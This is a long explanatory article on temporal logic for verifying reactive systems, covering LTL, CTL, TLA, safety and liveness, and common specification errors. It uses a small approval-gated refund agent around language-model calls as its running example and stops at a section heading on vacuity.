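# Verifying systems that run indefinitely: temporal logic from specification to deployed AI agents

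## Programs that finish and programs that keep running

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a program or device meets a stated requirement. Its oldest methods apply to programs that take an input, compute an output and stop. Much software instead keeps exchanging signals with its surroundings for as long as it runs, without working towards a final result. Computer scientists call these reactive systems. Examples include operating systems, telephone networks, chemical plant controllers, and AI agents that read messages and call tools. Since the late 1970s, researchers have stated the requirements for such systems in temporal logic, a family of logics whose formulas describe how things change over time. They have built methods around these logics for modelling a system, proving that every possible course of events in the model meets the requirement, and monitoring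 the real system while it runs.

All of this depends on a different notion of correctness from the classical one. The difference is easiest to see by applying the classical notion to a case where it fits and then to one where it does not.

### Correctness for a program that stops

A routine that sorts a list of numbers can be specified by a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is that the input is a finite list of numbers. The postcondition is that the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers, each as often as in the input. (Without the requirement to keep the same numbers, a routine that always returned the empty list would meet the postcondition.) The routine is partially correct if, whenever it starts on an input that meets the precondition and finishes, the output meets the postcondition. It is totally correct if it also always finishes on such inputs.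 A routine that loops forever on every input is therefore partially correct, because it never returns a wrong answer.

Neither definition restricts the intermediate states of the computation. The list may be in any order while the routine is running, and this does no harm because nobody reads it until the routine has finished.

Users and other programs can see what an operating system does at every moment while it runs, and it stops only when someone shuts it down or it crashes. The classical definitions of correctness still apply to it, but they aren't useful. Every operating system that never halts is partially correct, whatever it does to its users' files, and none is totally correct. The definitions therefore don't distinguish a system that shares a disk properly among its users for ten years from one that hangs at startup.

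Each request to an operating system can be treated as a small program with its own precondition and postcondition, but this works only for requests in isolation. When two users want the same printer, the right response to one depends on what the system has already granted the other. A system could also correctly handle every request it gets to, but never get to one user's. Treating the machine's whole working life as a single input and output doesn't work either, because later inputs depend on earlier outputs: a user reads an error message and then decides what to type. In *STATEMATE*, which describes a commercial design tool for such systems, Harel, Lachover and colleagues (1990) concluded that a specification has to relate inputs and outputs over time, not just list which outputs result from which inputs.

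### Pnueli's two concepts

The computer scientist Amir Pnueli gave the problem its lasting form in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). He observed that the established work on correctness had always dealt with what he called functional programs, which start, compute something and finish. This included even Susan Owicki's work on concurrent programs, which run several processes side by side but may still finish. Pnueli called the neglected kind cyclic programs. People run them to get a continuous response to outside stimuli, and for them, he wrote, "halting is rather an abnormal situation". Research on their correctness had only just begun, some of it in a paper that he and N. Francez had published the year before.

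He proposed that nearly everything people had meant by correctness, for programs of both kinds, came down to two concepts. Invariance means that a condition holds in every state of every possible execution. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another is guaranteed to follow, at the same moment or later. If H(t, p) stands for "p holds at time t", and time runs through the natural numbers, the two concepts look like this:

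- p is invariant: for every t, H(t, p).
- q eventually follows p: for every t₁ there is a t₂ ≥ t₁ such that, if H(t₁, p), then H(t₂, q).

Each requirement must hold for every execution of the program. Pnueli sorted requirements by the number of time variables they need. Invariance is the simplest kind because it needs only one, and eventuality comes next because it needs two.

Mutual exclusion is an invariant, since it requires that two programs sharing a resource are never both in the code that uses it. Freedom from deadlock, where every program is waiting for another and none can move, is also an invariant, as is the absence of division by zero. The basic requirement on an operating system, that it eventually grants each request, is an eventuality. The classical notions of partial and total correctness are special cases of these two kinds of property. Partial correctness is the invariant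 "if control is at the exit and the input met the precondition, then the output meets the postcondition", which is trivially true everywhere except at the exit. Total correctness is the eventuality that a program started at its entry point with an acceptable input reaches its exit point with a right output. The sorting routine therefore needs no separate theory, because it is a program for which only the times of entry and exit matter.

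A specification normally needs both concepts. An operating system can satisfy mutual exclusion by refusing every request. It can also satisfy the eventuality by granting every request on arrival, even if this interleaves two users' documents at the printer. Later work generalized the two concepts into the classes called safety and liveness properties.

Pnueli acknowledged that the pair leaves some requirements out. An eventuality has no deadline, so a grant after ten years satisfies it as well as one after ten milliseconds. It also doesn't require the system to grant requests in the order they were made. To require that user A, who asked first, gets the resource before user B, Pnueli needed four time variables: one for each request, one for the grant to A, and one ranging over the moments in between, at which B must not have received it.

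Pnueli also argued that a logic for the simplest programs does not need a notion of time. In a deterministic, sequential, well-structured program, the current location and the values of the loop counters determine exactly how far execution has got. A cyclic program keeps returning to the same location, which doesn't distinguish a first visit from a second, so the logic needs a separate way to refer to time. His earlier attempt with Francez had used an explicit clock variable, which he now thought too powerful for the purpose because it hid which properties of time the argument used. He replaced it with a fragment of an existing tense logic, with one operator for "always from now on" and one for "at some time from now on". Leslie Lamport set out to clarify the logical foundations of the approach in a reply, *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*. He credited Pnueli with introducing temporal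 logic as a basis for proofs about concurrent programs, and said that it had unified the earlier proof methods.

### Reactive systems

The term that replaced "cyclic" came out of a documentation problem. From December 1982 the logician David Harel spent one day a week at Israel Aircraft Industries, where engineers were building the electronics for the Lavi fighter aircraft. In *Statecharts in the Making* (2009) he recalls that the radar engineers could give him the precise algorithm for measuring the distance to a target. When he asked what happened if the pilot pressed a certain button, they looked up the clause in a two-volume specification (900 or 1,000 pages per volume, according to the longer 2007 version of his memoir). He would then ask whether this was still true with an infrared missile locked on a ground target, and they would find a clause in the other volume with a different answer.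 By the eighth or ninth question, even the air force, which had ordered the aircraft, did not know the answer.

The engineers had no trouble with the distance algorithm, which is a function from measurements to a number. What the button does depends on everything that has happened before the pilot presses it. Harel and Pnueli (1985), in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, gave the name "reactive" to systems dominated by this second kind of behaviour, and identified describing their behaviour as the hard part of developing them. Harel (1987), in *Statecharts*, contrasted them with transformational systems, for which it is usually enough to specify a relation between inputs and outputs. The behaviour of a reactive system is a set of allowed sequences of events, conditions and actions, sometimes with timing constraints. Manna and Pnueli, in a textbook on verifying such systems, say that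 a reactive system maintains an interaction with its environment rather than computing a final value and terminating.

A single system often contains both kinds of program. An aircraft's electronics are reactive as a whole but include a transformational algorithm for calculating distance. Harel and colleagues built STATEMATE to deal with what controls the computational parts of a system, and left the computational parts themselves to other methods. They gave the example of a cash machine. Suppose a designer has identified two functions, one that identifies the customer and one that reports the balance, and has noted that an account number can pass from the first to the second. This list of functions and data flows doesn't specify when the number passes, how often, or in response to what, and most of the requirements on a cash machine concern those details.

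### States, runs and environments

To prove anything about sequences of events one needs a mathematical object that produces them. Pnueli's is very plain. A *state* is a complete description of the system at one moment: for a program, the values of its variables and the place that control has reached. A *transition system* consists of a set S of states, a relation R that holds between a state and each of its possible successors, and an initial state s₀. Ostroff (1994), in *Specifying and Verifying Real-Time Reactive Systems in TTM/RTTL*, uses an initial condition in place of the single state, so that a system may start in any of several. A *run* is an infinite sequence

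s₀, s₁, s₂, …

that begins in an initial state and in which R holds between each state and the next. (A program that stops fits in as well, if one lets its last state repeat forever.) The only restriction on the subject matter is that change comes in discrete steps. Pnueli mentions programs that drive robots, engineering systems in general and even biological ones, and Lamport's *A Formal Basis for the Specification of Concurrent Systems* claims, explicitly without arguing for it, that such sequences can represent the behaviour of every discrete system, in hardware or software.

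The modeller chooses what counts as one step, and that choice can determine which errors appear in the model. Pnueli's example is the assignment y := f(y), which a modeller may treat as a single indivisible step. A modeller who worries that a second program might change y between reading and writing it will instead split the assignment into t := f(y) followed by y := t. The split model includes runs in which the second program's change is lost. Because the unsplit model has no such runs, a proof about it would not show whether the actual program can lose the change.

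A requirement divides all conceivable runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a system is correct when every one of its runs is acceptable. A system can have many runs because R typically allows a state more than one successor, which is called *nondeterminism*. Some nondeterminism comes from scheduling, because the model leaves open which program moves next when several share a machine. Some comes from details that are deliberately left vague because they should not matter. Much of it comes from the *environment*, which is everything the system interacts with but does not control, including users, tools, networks and other programs. Ostroff's examples are the machinery, sensors and actuators around an embedded controller, which the programmer commands only in part. The environment's moves are steps in the model like any others, except that the designer does not choose them. Nondeterminism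 involves no probabilities, so a single unacceptable run makes a system incorrect, even if it would occur only once in a million days.

Taken without restriction, this is too harsh. If the model leaves the choice of the next program entirely open, some of its runs never choose the second program at all, and no eventuality that depends on that program can hold. Real schedulers do not behave like that. A *fairness* condition removes such runs from consideration. Pnueli, who wanted to prove termination, required that no processor be held up indefinitely while it is able to move. His formal version is blunter: he groups the steps into a finite number of actions, one for each processor, and admits only runs in which no action disappears for good. Ostroff separates three grades:

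- A spontaneous transition may happen whenever it is possible, or may never happen. The failure of a device is his example.
- A just transition must happen eventually if it stays possible without interruption.
- A fair transition must happen eventually if it becomes possible infinitely often, even with interruptions.

Fairness is a condition on whole runs. No finite stretch of a run can violate it, because a neglected program might still get its turn later.

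### Where a language-model agent belongs

A single call to a language model is transformational, since it takes in a text and returns a text. The same input can lead to different outputs because the software usually draws each word at random from the probabilities that the model assigns. In principle, a postcondition can still specify the call, because it can allow many outputs for one input.

An agent consists of a loop around such calls. The software sends the model a conversation and a list of available tools, and the model's output contains a request to use one of them. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Users may send new messages at any point, and the tools act on databases, mailboxes and payment systems that other people are using too. The loop is reactive even when the task has an end. An agent that delivers a correct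 report after two hours may have emailed the wrong customer in the first ten minutes, and checking a postcondition on the report would not reveal the mistake. Like the cash machine's inventory of functions, the list of tools determines what the agent can do but not when it does it.

The Lavi engineers understood the transformational parts of their system better than the reactive ones. In a language-model agent, the transformational part is harder to specify, because nobody can write a postcondition for a good reply as one can for a sorted list. The loop around the model, however, is ordinary code of modest size. Methods for reactive systems apply to this loop, most easily when a requirement depends on the order of actions rather than the quality of a text.

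### The refund agent

A very small agent is enough to illustrate the methods. It pays refunds to customers, and it may do so only with an approval that someone else grants and can withdraw.

Two variables describe its state. The phase is check, prepare or refund. The variable ok is true when the approval is valid now, and false otherwise. In check, the agent moves to prepare if ok is true and otherwise stays in check. From prepare it always moves to refund. In refund it pays, then returns to check. The environment sets ok and may change it at any step, including one on which the agent changes phase. To decide whether to leave check, the agent uses the value of ok before the step. The agent starts in check, with ok either true or false.

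Three phases and two values of ok make six states. In each state, the agent's rule fixes the next phase and the environment can set ok to either value, so each state has two successors, for twelve transitions in all.

| Current state | Initial? | Next state if the environment makes or leaves ok true | Next state if the environment makes or leaves ok false |
|---|---|---|---|
| check, ok true | yes | prepare, ok true | prepare, ok false |
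| check, ok false | yes | check, ok true | check, ok false |
| prepare, ok true | no | refund, ok true | refund, ok false |
| prepare, ok false | no | refund, ok true | refund, ok false |
| refund, ok true | no | check, ok true | check, ok false |
| refund, ok false | no | check, ok true | check, ok false |

All the nondeterminism comes from the environment. Everything that happens inside a phase, such as a language model call that drafts the refund during prepare, counts as part of one step. The formal model also omits amounts, customers, and whether an approval has already been used, all of which would matter in a real business.

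Even so, its runs differ in instructive ways. In one of them the approval stays valid throughout and the agent goes round the three phases forever, paying each time. In another the approval never comes, and the agent remains in check for good. A third begins

(check, ok true), (prepare, ok true), (refund, ok false), …

Here the approval was valid when the agent checked it, but someone withdrew it before the payment. So the condition "whenever the agent is in refund, ok is true" is not an invariant of this system. The eventuality "whenever ok is true, the agent pays at that moment or later" does hold, because every state where ok is true is either a refund state or leads to one within two steps, whatever the environment does. The problem is that the agent still pays if the approval lapses before it reaches the refund state.

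The definition includes no fairness condition, and every change of ok is spontaneous in Ostroff's sense. Declaring the step from (check, ok false) to (check, ok true) just would exclude the run that waits forever, but this would be a claim about the people who grant approvals, and nothing in the agent's code could make it true. Declaring the step from (prepare, ok true) to (refund, ok true) fair would exclude a run in which the agent keeps reaching prepare with a valid approval but always loses it just before the payment. Justice would not exclude this run, because the step is possible only once in each round. Neither condition prevents the bad payment in the third run, because that payment happens in the third state and a fairness condition restricts only what goes on forever.

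## Stating requirements in temporal logic

Invariance and eventuality cover the simplest requirements. Combining these into larger requirements that a computer can process takes a formal language, most commonly linear temporal logic (LTL). *Verification of Concurrent Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1981) presented a version with four temporal operators, which are still the usual ones. LTL formulas start from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false in a single state, such as "ok" or "the phase is refund". If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ (not φ), φ ∧ ψ (and), φ ∨ ψ (or), φ → ψ (if φ, then ψ), X φ, F φ, G φ and φ U ψ.

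Each formula is true or false of a run. Let σ be the run s₀, s₁, s₂, … and let σᵏ be what remains of it after deleting the first k states. An atomic proposition is true of σ if it is true in s₀, and ¬, ∧, ∨ and → work as in ordinary logic. The temporal operators have these truth conditions:

| Formula | Name | True of σ when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true of σ¹ | X prepare: the agent is in prepare one step from now |
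| F φ | eventually | φ is true of σᵏ for some k ≥ 0 | F refund: the agent pays now or later |
| G φ | always | φ is true of σᵏ for every k ≥ 0 | G ¬refund: the agent never pays |
| φ U ψ | until | for some k ≥ 0, ψ is true of σᵏ, and φ is true of σⁱ for every i < k | check U prepare: the agent stays in check until it moves to prepare |

The run that begins (check, ok true), (prepare, ok true), (refund, ok false) satisfies the first, second and fourth examples and violates the third. The future includes the present, so the first state alone is enough for this run to satisfy F ok.

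Operators can be nested. GF refund means that the agent pays infinitely often, and FG ok means that from some point on the approval stays valid. The until formula φ U ψ requires ψ to occur eventually. The formula ¬refund U ok ("no payment until there is an approval") is therefore false of a run in which the approval never comes and the agent never pays, although nothing has gone wrong. Manna and Pnueli also give a weak form, usually written W, which does not require ψ to occur. The formula φ W ψ abbreviates G φ ∨ (φ U ψ).

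A system satisfies a formula when every one of its runs does, so it can fail both a formula and its negation. The refund agent fails F refund because the approval may never come, and it fails the negation, G ¬refund, because the approval may come.

### Two requirements for the refund agent

The agent's main requirements are

G(refund → ok)

G(request → F reply)

The first means that the approval is valid whenever the agent pays. The run above violates it, but the agent satisfies the similar formula ¬refund W ok, because it can't reach its first payment without having seen a valid approval. That formula is much weaker, since a single approval permits every later payment. It is easy to write one while meaning the other.

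In the second requirement, request is true when a customer's claim arrives, and reply is true when the agent sends a payment or a refusal. The six-state model has no variable for either, so checking this requirement means adding both. An agent that replies only by paying would fail the requirement, because a customer whose claim is never approved would wait forever.

### Safety and liveness

The two formulas belong to the two classes of property, safety and liveness, that have organized the subject since Lamport (1977) named them in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport separated the classes because they need quite different proof techniques. He recalls in a later note on the paper that he borrowed the names from Petri nets, an older graphical notation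 for concurrent processes. The first safety property he proved in the paper is about a buffer that holds up to b messages. The sender never adds to the buffer when it is full, and the receiver never takes from it when it is empty.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) turned these descriptions into definitions. It defines a property as any set P of infinite sequences of states. Below, α is a finite sequence of states, β is an infinite one, and αβ is α followed by β.

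- P is a safety property if every σ outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if for every α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

Here α and β range over all sequences of states, including those the system under study could never produce. The classification therefore depends only on the requirement.

"Never pay without approval" is a safety property. A run violates G(refund → ok) exactly when it contains a state in which the agent pays while ok is false, and nothing that happens later, such as recovering the money, can undo the violation. In the run above, the first three states are enough to establish the violation.

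"Always eventually reply" is a liveness property because no finite record can show a violation. Any finite beginning, however many requests it leaves unanswered, can be continued with one reply and no further requests, and the resulting run satisfies G(request → F reply). The same argument works for GF reply if the continuation contains a reply in every state.

A deadline changes the classification. "Reply within ten steps" is the formula

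G(request → (reply ∨ X reply ∨ XX reply ∨ …))

with the last term containing ten X's. A run that violates it contains a state with a request and no reply, followed by ten more states without a reply. After those eleven states any reply is too late, so this is a safety property. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, makes the same point about real time: the requirement that something happen within a fixed period is stronger than the requirement that it eventually happen, and it is a safety property.

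Liveness is useful in practice, even though every user has some deadline. Lamport concedes that it is useless in theory, because a program that finishes after a billion years satisfies it. But proving eventual termination is easier than proving a time limit, and a program that never finishes can't meet any deadline. Liveness also catches systems that do nothing, such as a refund agent that satisfies G(refund → ok) by never leaving check.

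Alpern and Schneider deliberately made their definition of liveness permissive, and they considered two narrower ones. One was absolute liveness, proposed by A. P. Sistla, which requires that any run satisfying the property still satisfy it after any finite sequence is added to the front. This excludes G(request → F reply), because a run without requests or replies satisfies the formula, but the same run with a single request in front of it does not. They rejected this definition because answering requests is a very clear case of "something must happen". They didn't claim to have proved their own definition correct, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well defined. Instead, they asked anyone who preferred a stricter definition to produce a property that meets theirs but doesn't seem to be liveness.

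### Splitting a requirement in two

Many requirements belong to neither class. The formula ¬refund U ok is not a liveness property, because once a refund is paid before any approval, no continuation can satisfy the formula. It isn't a safety property either, because a run with no refund and no approval violates it, yet every finite beginning of that run has a continuation that satisfies it. The formula is equivalent to the conjunction of ¬refund W ok, which is a safety property, and F ok, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be written as such a conjunction.

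Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained from the definitions alone. Given a property P, let C be the set of runs all of whose finite beginnings have some continuation in P. C contains P. It is also a safety property, because any run outside C has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, so every run with that beginning is outside C. Let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside C. A run in both C and L must be in P, so P is the intersection of C and L.

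The last step is to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, every continuation of α lies outside C and is therefore in L.

For ¬refund U ok, C is ¬refund W ok and L is F(ok ∨ refund), which is weaker than F ok. Combining C with either L or F ok gives the original requirement, so the liveness half isn't unique. C is the strongest safety property that follows from P, so it excludes every behavior that a finite observation could show to violate P. Safety properties are proved by an invariance argument, as Alpern and Schneider note, and liveness properties by finding a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever.

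If there are at least two states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, including G(refund → ok). For any property P and two different states a and b, adding to P all the runs that end in a repeated forever gives a liveness property, and so does adding all the runs that end in b repeated forever. No run can end both ways, so the intersection of the two enlarged sets is P. A finite record may therefore refute two requirements taken together even if no finite record can refute either one alone.

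### Linear and branching time

An LTL formula is true or false of a single run. In a branching-time logic, a formula is true or false of a state, depending on all the futures possible from it. In his 1980 reply to Pnueli, Lamport explained the difference with the words "sometime" and "not never". In linear time they mean the same thing, because there is only one future. In branching time, "sometime" means that the event occurs in every possible future, and "not never" means that it occurs in at least one. When the refund agent is in check without an approval, a payment is "not never" but not "sometime", because it occurs in some possible futures but not all of them.

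Computation tree logic (CTL), the best-known branching-time logic, makes the choice explicit by attaching A (in every future) or E (in some future) to each temporal operator. The CTL formula AG EF refund means that, from every reachable state, some course of events leads to a payment. The refund agent satisfies this formula, because an approval can always still come. No LTL formula is equivalent to it, as a second system shows. That system can only stay in check forever, without an approval. Its single run is also a run of the refund agent, so it satisfies every LTL formula that the refund agent satisfies, but it doesn't satisfy AG EF refund.

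LTL can also express properties that CTL cannot, such as FG ok. Suppose an approval starts out valid and someone may withdraw it once, for one step, after which it stays valid forever. Every run satisfies FG ok. The obvious CTL translation, AF AG ok, requires every run to reach a state from which no withdrawal is possible. In the run where nobody ever withdraws the approval, withdrawal always remains possible, so the run never reaches such a state.

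Lamport compared a linear-time logic with a branching-time logic and proved that neither was more expressive than the other. He recommended linear time for concurrent programs and branching time for nondeterministic ones. In his later book, he writes that knowing something might happen, without knowing how likely it is, has "almost no practical use" except as a check that a model describes the real system. This seems right for payments, since the possibility of an approval doesn't help a customer who is waiting for one. It is less convincing for a requirement that is about possibility, such as "an operator can always halt the agent". However, AG EF halted doesn't quite express that requirement. E ranges over everyone's choices, including the agent's, so the formula could be true only because the agent might choose to stop.

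### Sessions, deadlines, payees and chance

LTL assumes infinite runs, but a customer's session with an agent ends. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of verification for agents that use language models, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) therefore define requirements on an agent's plan in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. They call any LTLf formula of this kind a "safety property", including ones that Alpern and Schneider would class as liveness. In LTLf, G means "at every position up to the last" and F means "at some position up to the last", while X φ is false at the last position because there is no next one. Under these definitions, a session that ends with an unanswered request violates G(request → F reply), and the session's log is enough to show the violation.

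Other formulas lose their usual meaning on finite traces, where GF p and FG p both reduce to "p is true at the last position". Someone also has to decide what counts as the end of a trace. Checking each session separately works for a rule that requires confirming a customer's identity before a payment. It can't enforce a monthly limit on one customer's refunds, because no single session contains the violation.

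Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, as in G(request → F≤10 reply). If the unit is a step, this only abbreviates the string of X's above. If the unit is a second, the model has to include a clock. The choice of unit matters for an agent whose steps may each contain a language-model call of unpredictable duration. Lamport prefers to represent time with an ordinary variable, *now*, which certain steps increase.

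That approach can fail if the model allows infinitely many steps before a deadline. If a request arrives at time t and the limit is d seconds, a carelessly written model may let the clock advance to t + d/2, then to t + 2d/3, then to t + 3d/4, and so on. The deadline never arrives, so the agent never misses it. Requiring that the clock variable *now* eventually exceeds any given number excludes such runs. This requirement is a liveness property, even though the deadline is a safety property.

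The proposition ok also doesn't record whose refund somebody approved. If an employee approves a refund to Alice and the agent pays Bob, G(refund → ok) is still true. First-order temporal logic solves this with variables that stand for individuals:

∀x ∀m G(pay(x, m) → approved(x, m))

A requirement can quantify over data, as in "for every customer x and amount m, the agent pays m to x only while an approval for that customer and amount is valid." Manna and Pnueli's first-order temporal logic distinguishes local symbols, whose values may change from state to state, from global symbols, whose values stay fixed, and allows quantifiers only over global variables. In ∀x G(request(x) → F reply(x)), x therefore refers to the same customer in the request and the reply, even if they are days apart. Without the variable, one reply to Alice would count as a reply to every earlier request. For a fixed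 list of customers and amounts, the quantifiers abbreviate a long conjunction. Over unlimited domains, the logic is so expressive that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula is valid.

A language model chooses its words at random, so it may be unable to meet a requirement that every run must satisfy. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts bounds on probabilities instead. A typical formula requires that, from every state with a request, the probability of a reply within ten steps is at least 0.99. Even requiring a probability of one differs from an ordinary LTL requirement. If the approval arrives with probability ½ at each step, independently of the past, it eventually arrives with probability one. LTL's F ok is still false of the system, because a run in which the approval never arrives is possible.

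The drawback of PCTL is that its formulas need a model with a probability for every random step. One might estimate the language model's probabilities from samples, but it's much less clear what probability to assign to an employee withdrawing an approval, or to the next move of a customer who is trying to trick the agent.

### TLA

While others were adding operators to temporal logic, Lamport (1990), in *A Temporal Logic of Actions*, went the other way. He thought that Pnueli's original logic was simple and elegant but couldn't describe programs completely. His own logic, TLA, keeps "always" (which he writes □) as its only basic temporal operator, and adds formulas about pairs of successive states. In these formulas x is the value of a variable before a step and x′ is its value after the step. One of his examples is

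(x = 0 ∧ y = 0) ∧ □[x′ = x + 1 ∧ y′ = y + 2x + 1] ⇒ □(y = x²)

The part before the arrow ⇒ ("implies") is a complete program that starts both variables at zero and updates them at every step. The part after the arrow is a requirement, and the whole formula means that the program meets it. Proving this takes little more than the identity (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1. The main argument for TLA is that a single language describes both programs and requirements, and the proofs are mostly ordinary algebra. The refund agent has the form Init ∧ □[Next], where Init is phase = check and Next lists the permitted steps, including phase = prepare ∧ phase′ = refund.

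The square brackets also permit steps in which none of the program's variables change. Lamport gives the example of a clock that shows hours and minutes. If its description required a change at every step, it would become false once a display of seconds was added, because most steps would change only the seconds. TLA therefore allows only formulas whose truth doesn't depend on adding or removing steps in which nothing changes, so it has no X operator and can't express "within ten steps".

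TLA has no U operator and cannot directly express that x must equal 1 before it can equal 2. A specification can instead add a variable that records the past. For the refund agent, a variable called seen could become true at the first valid approval and stay true, and □(phase = refund ⇒ seen) then replaces ¬refund W ok. Lamport shows that with one added variable, TLA can express any safety property that ordinary mathematics can describe.

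### What the formulas cannot express

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, the creator of the coding agent Claude Code, mentioned that a Claude model had found concurrency errors in code using TLA+, the specification language that Lamport developed from TLA. Some readers concluded that formal methods would solve the problems of software development by AI agents. Wayne (2026), who teaches and promotes TLA+, responded in *What TLA+ can and can't check* with a list of requirements that the language cannot express.

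Some properties on Wayne's list cannot be expressed in TLA+ but can be expressed in other temporal logics. LTL can express "Pressing delete and then undo gives back the original state" with X, because the property concerns two steps. CTL can express that a game is winnable, which is a statement about possibility. Wayne also says that TLA+ cannot define properties over real time. This needs qualifying, because Lamport represents time with a clock variable, although he is unsure how useful the TLA+ tools are for real-time programs.

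Hyperproperties are a more serious limit. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs that one cannot check by looking at each run separately. Wayne's example is that a phone should never use more power in energy-saving mode than it would for the same actions in normal mode. Refuting this takes two runs, one in each mode. Many security requirements are also hyperproperties, such as the requirement that a secret must not influence a system's output.

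A small example shows why LTL cannot express that requirement. Suppose a secret is either 0 or 1. System A always outputs 0 and system B always outputs 1, so neither reveals the secret. System C outputs the secret itself. When the secret is 0, C behaves as A does, and when it is 1, C behaves as B does, so every run of C is also a run of A or B. Any LTL formula that A and B both satisfy is therefore true of C as well, even though C reveals the secret. Similarly, you can't tell from one message to Bob whether it would have been different if the refund agent hadn't read Alice's bank details.

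Wayne mentions self-composition as one workaround. The modeller treats two copies of the system as a single system and gives them the same public inputs but different secrets. "Their outputs are equal" is then an ordinary invariant of the pair. Two copies of a language-model agent may choose different words by chance, so the modeller would have to give both copies the same random draws or compare the probabilities of their outputs.

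Wayne also counts statistical requirements, such as 95 percent of responses arriving within 5 milliseconds, as hyperproperties. A probabilistic logic can express some of these requirements, but TLA+ cannot.

The first limit on his list applies to every logic. Nobody can prove that an app recognizes birds without a formal definition of a bird. Similarly, "the agent does no harm" can be written as the LTL formula G ¬harm, but temporal logic provides no way to determine whether harm is true in a given state. Someone has to supply a rule for that. If the rule is a list of events, such as paying without an approval or deleting a customer's records, the formula has a precise meaning but doesn't cover any harm missing from the list. The rule could instead be a second language model's verdict on the agent's messages, in which case even a perfect proof would establish only that the second model never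 classifies them as harmful.

A further difficulty with "The agent is helpful" is that it may not be a condition on single states or single runs. It could mean that the agent usually helps, which requires probabilities, or that customers do better than they would have with a human clerk, which requires a comparison with events that never took place.

The refund agent avoids these questions by leaving them to a person. The model doesn't define when a customer deserves a refund. An employee decides, and ok records the decision. A proof of G(refund → ok) would guarantee that the agent pays only with a valid approval, but the employee might still have approved a refund that the customer didn't deserve.

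## Checking that a formula says what was meant

A proof of G(refund → ok) shows that the system meets the requirement only if the formula states that requirement correctly. A verification tool cannot detect a mismatch, because the formula is the only version of the requirement it is given. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes a research talk on robot planning that opened with a short introduction to LTL. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience spotted, though the audience had some knowledge of LTL.

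Such mistakes often involve only one or two symbols. The table lists six for the refund agent, each with a run on which one of the two formulas, intended and written, is true and the other false.

| Intended | Written instead | Run that exposes the mistake | On this run the written formula is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request eventually gets a reply: G(request → F reply) | F(request → reply) | The first state has no request. A request comes later and nobody ever answers it. | true, should be false |
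| Never pay without a valid approval: G(refund → ok) | refund → ok | The agent pays in the third state, after someone has withdrawn the approval. | true, should be false |
| No payment before the first approval: ¬refund W ok | ¬refund U ok | No approval ever comes and the agent never pays. | false, should be true |
| The approval lasts up to and including the payment: ok U (refund ∧ ok) | ok U refund | The approval is valid in check and prepare but not in refund. | true, should be false |
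| A check that finds a valid approval leads to a payment: G((check ∧ ok) → F refund) | G((check ∧ ok) → X refund) | The agent goes through prepare before it pays. | false, should be true |
| Exactly one payment: ¬refund U (refund ∧ X G ¬refund) | F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund) | The agent pays twice and then never again. | true, should be false |

The formula F(request → reply) is almost impossible to violate. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a single moment without a request satisfies the formula, even if every later request goes unanswered. Leaving out G is just as damaging, because without it refund → ok restricts only the initial state, and the agent never starts in refund.

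The English word "until" is ambiguous in two ways. It often leaves open whether the awaited event will come, whereas U requires it. It also leaves unclear what happens to the first condition when the event comes. *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk on teaching LTL (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), contrasts a reading of "x until y" in which x must become false when y becomes true with one in which it need not. LTL allows x to be either true or false at that point, so ok U refund allows a refund just after the approval has lapsed.

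X counts steps of the model, which the modeller chose. In the six-state model, the agent always pays the refund exactly two steps after a check that finds a valid approval, so G((check ∧ ok) → X X refund) is true. If a programmer splits prepare into drafting and sending, the formula becomes false, although customers would see no difference.

People usually notice when a formula is too strong, because the model checker (a program that searches a model for a run that breaks the formula) returns a run that they can see is acceptable. A formula that is too weak is harder to notice, because the checker reports success and people rarely investigate a success.

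### How people misread LTL

Greenman and colleagues tested people with some training in LTL in four rounds between 2020 and 2022. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another, and the team chose the most revealing ones for later surveys. They then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who mostly worked in formal methods, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula. The subject matter was deliberately simple, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

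| Participants | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G, which happened in at least one answer to every writing question. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud mistook U for its weak form, as did two of the researchers. Four of the researchers' answers treated F as if it referred to the first time something happens. The "exactly one payment" row has the same mistake, because F there can refer to the last of several payments.

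The paper itself wrongly calls the formula (G red) U (¬red) unsatisfiable. Any run that starts with the red light off satisfies it, because ¬red is true at the first step and so G red never has to be true.

A follow-up study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, included 24 respondents recruited through a research symposium on temporal logic over finite traces. Of the formulas these respondents wrote, 33.68 percent were wrong. Students new to LTL got 63 to 66 percent wrong, though on different questions. Some mistakes were specific to finite traces. Seven respondents described G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) as a pattern in which the red light goes off and comes back on. No finite trace in which the red light ever comes on can satisfy this formula, because each red state requires another one two steps later. Someone writing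 rules for an agent's sessions, which are finite traces, could easily make the same mistake.

These percentages probably overstate the errors in finished specifications. The participants worked without verification tools and had no real system in mind, and some of the symposium's attendees had only 15 minutes. But the formulas were also far shorter than most industrial ones. And as Greenman and colleagues point out in the first study, tools don't help when the system and the formula share a mistake, because there is then no counterexample.

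### Vacuity

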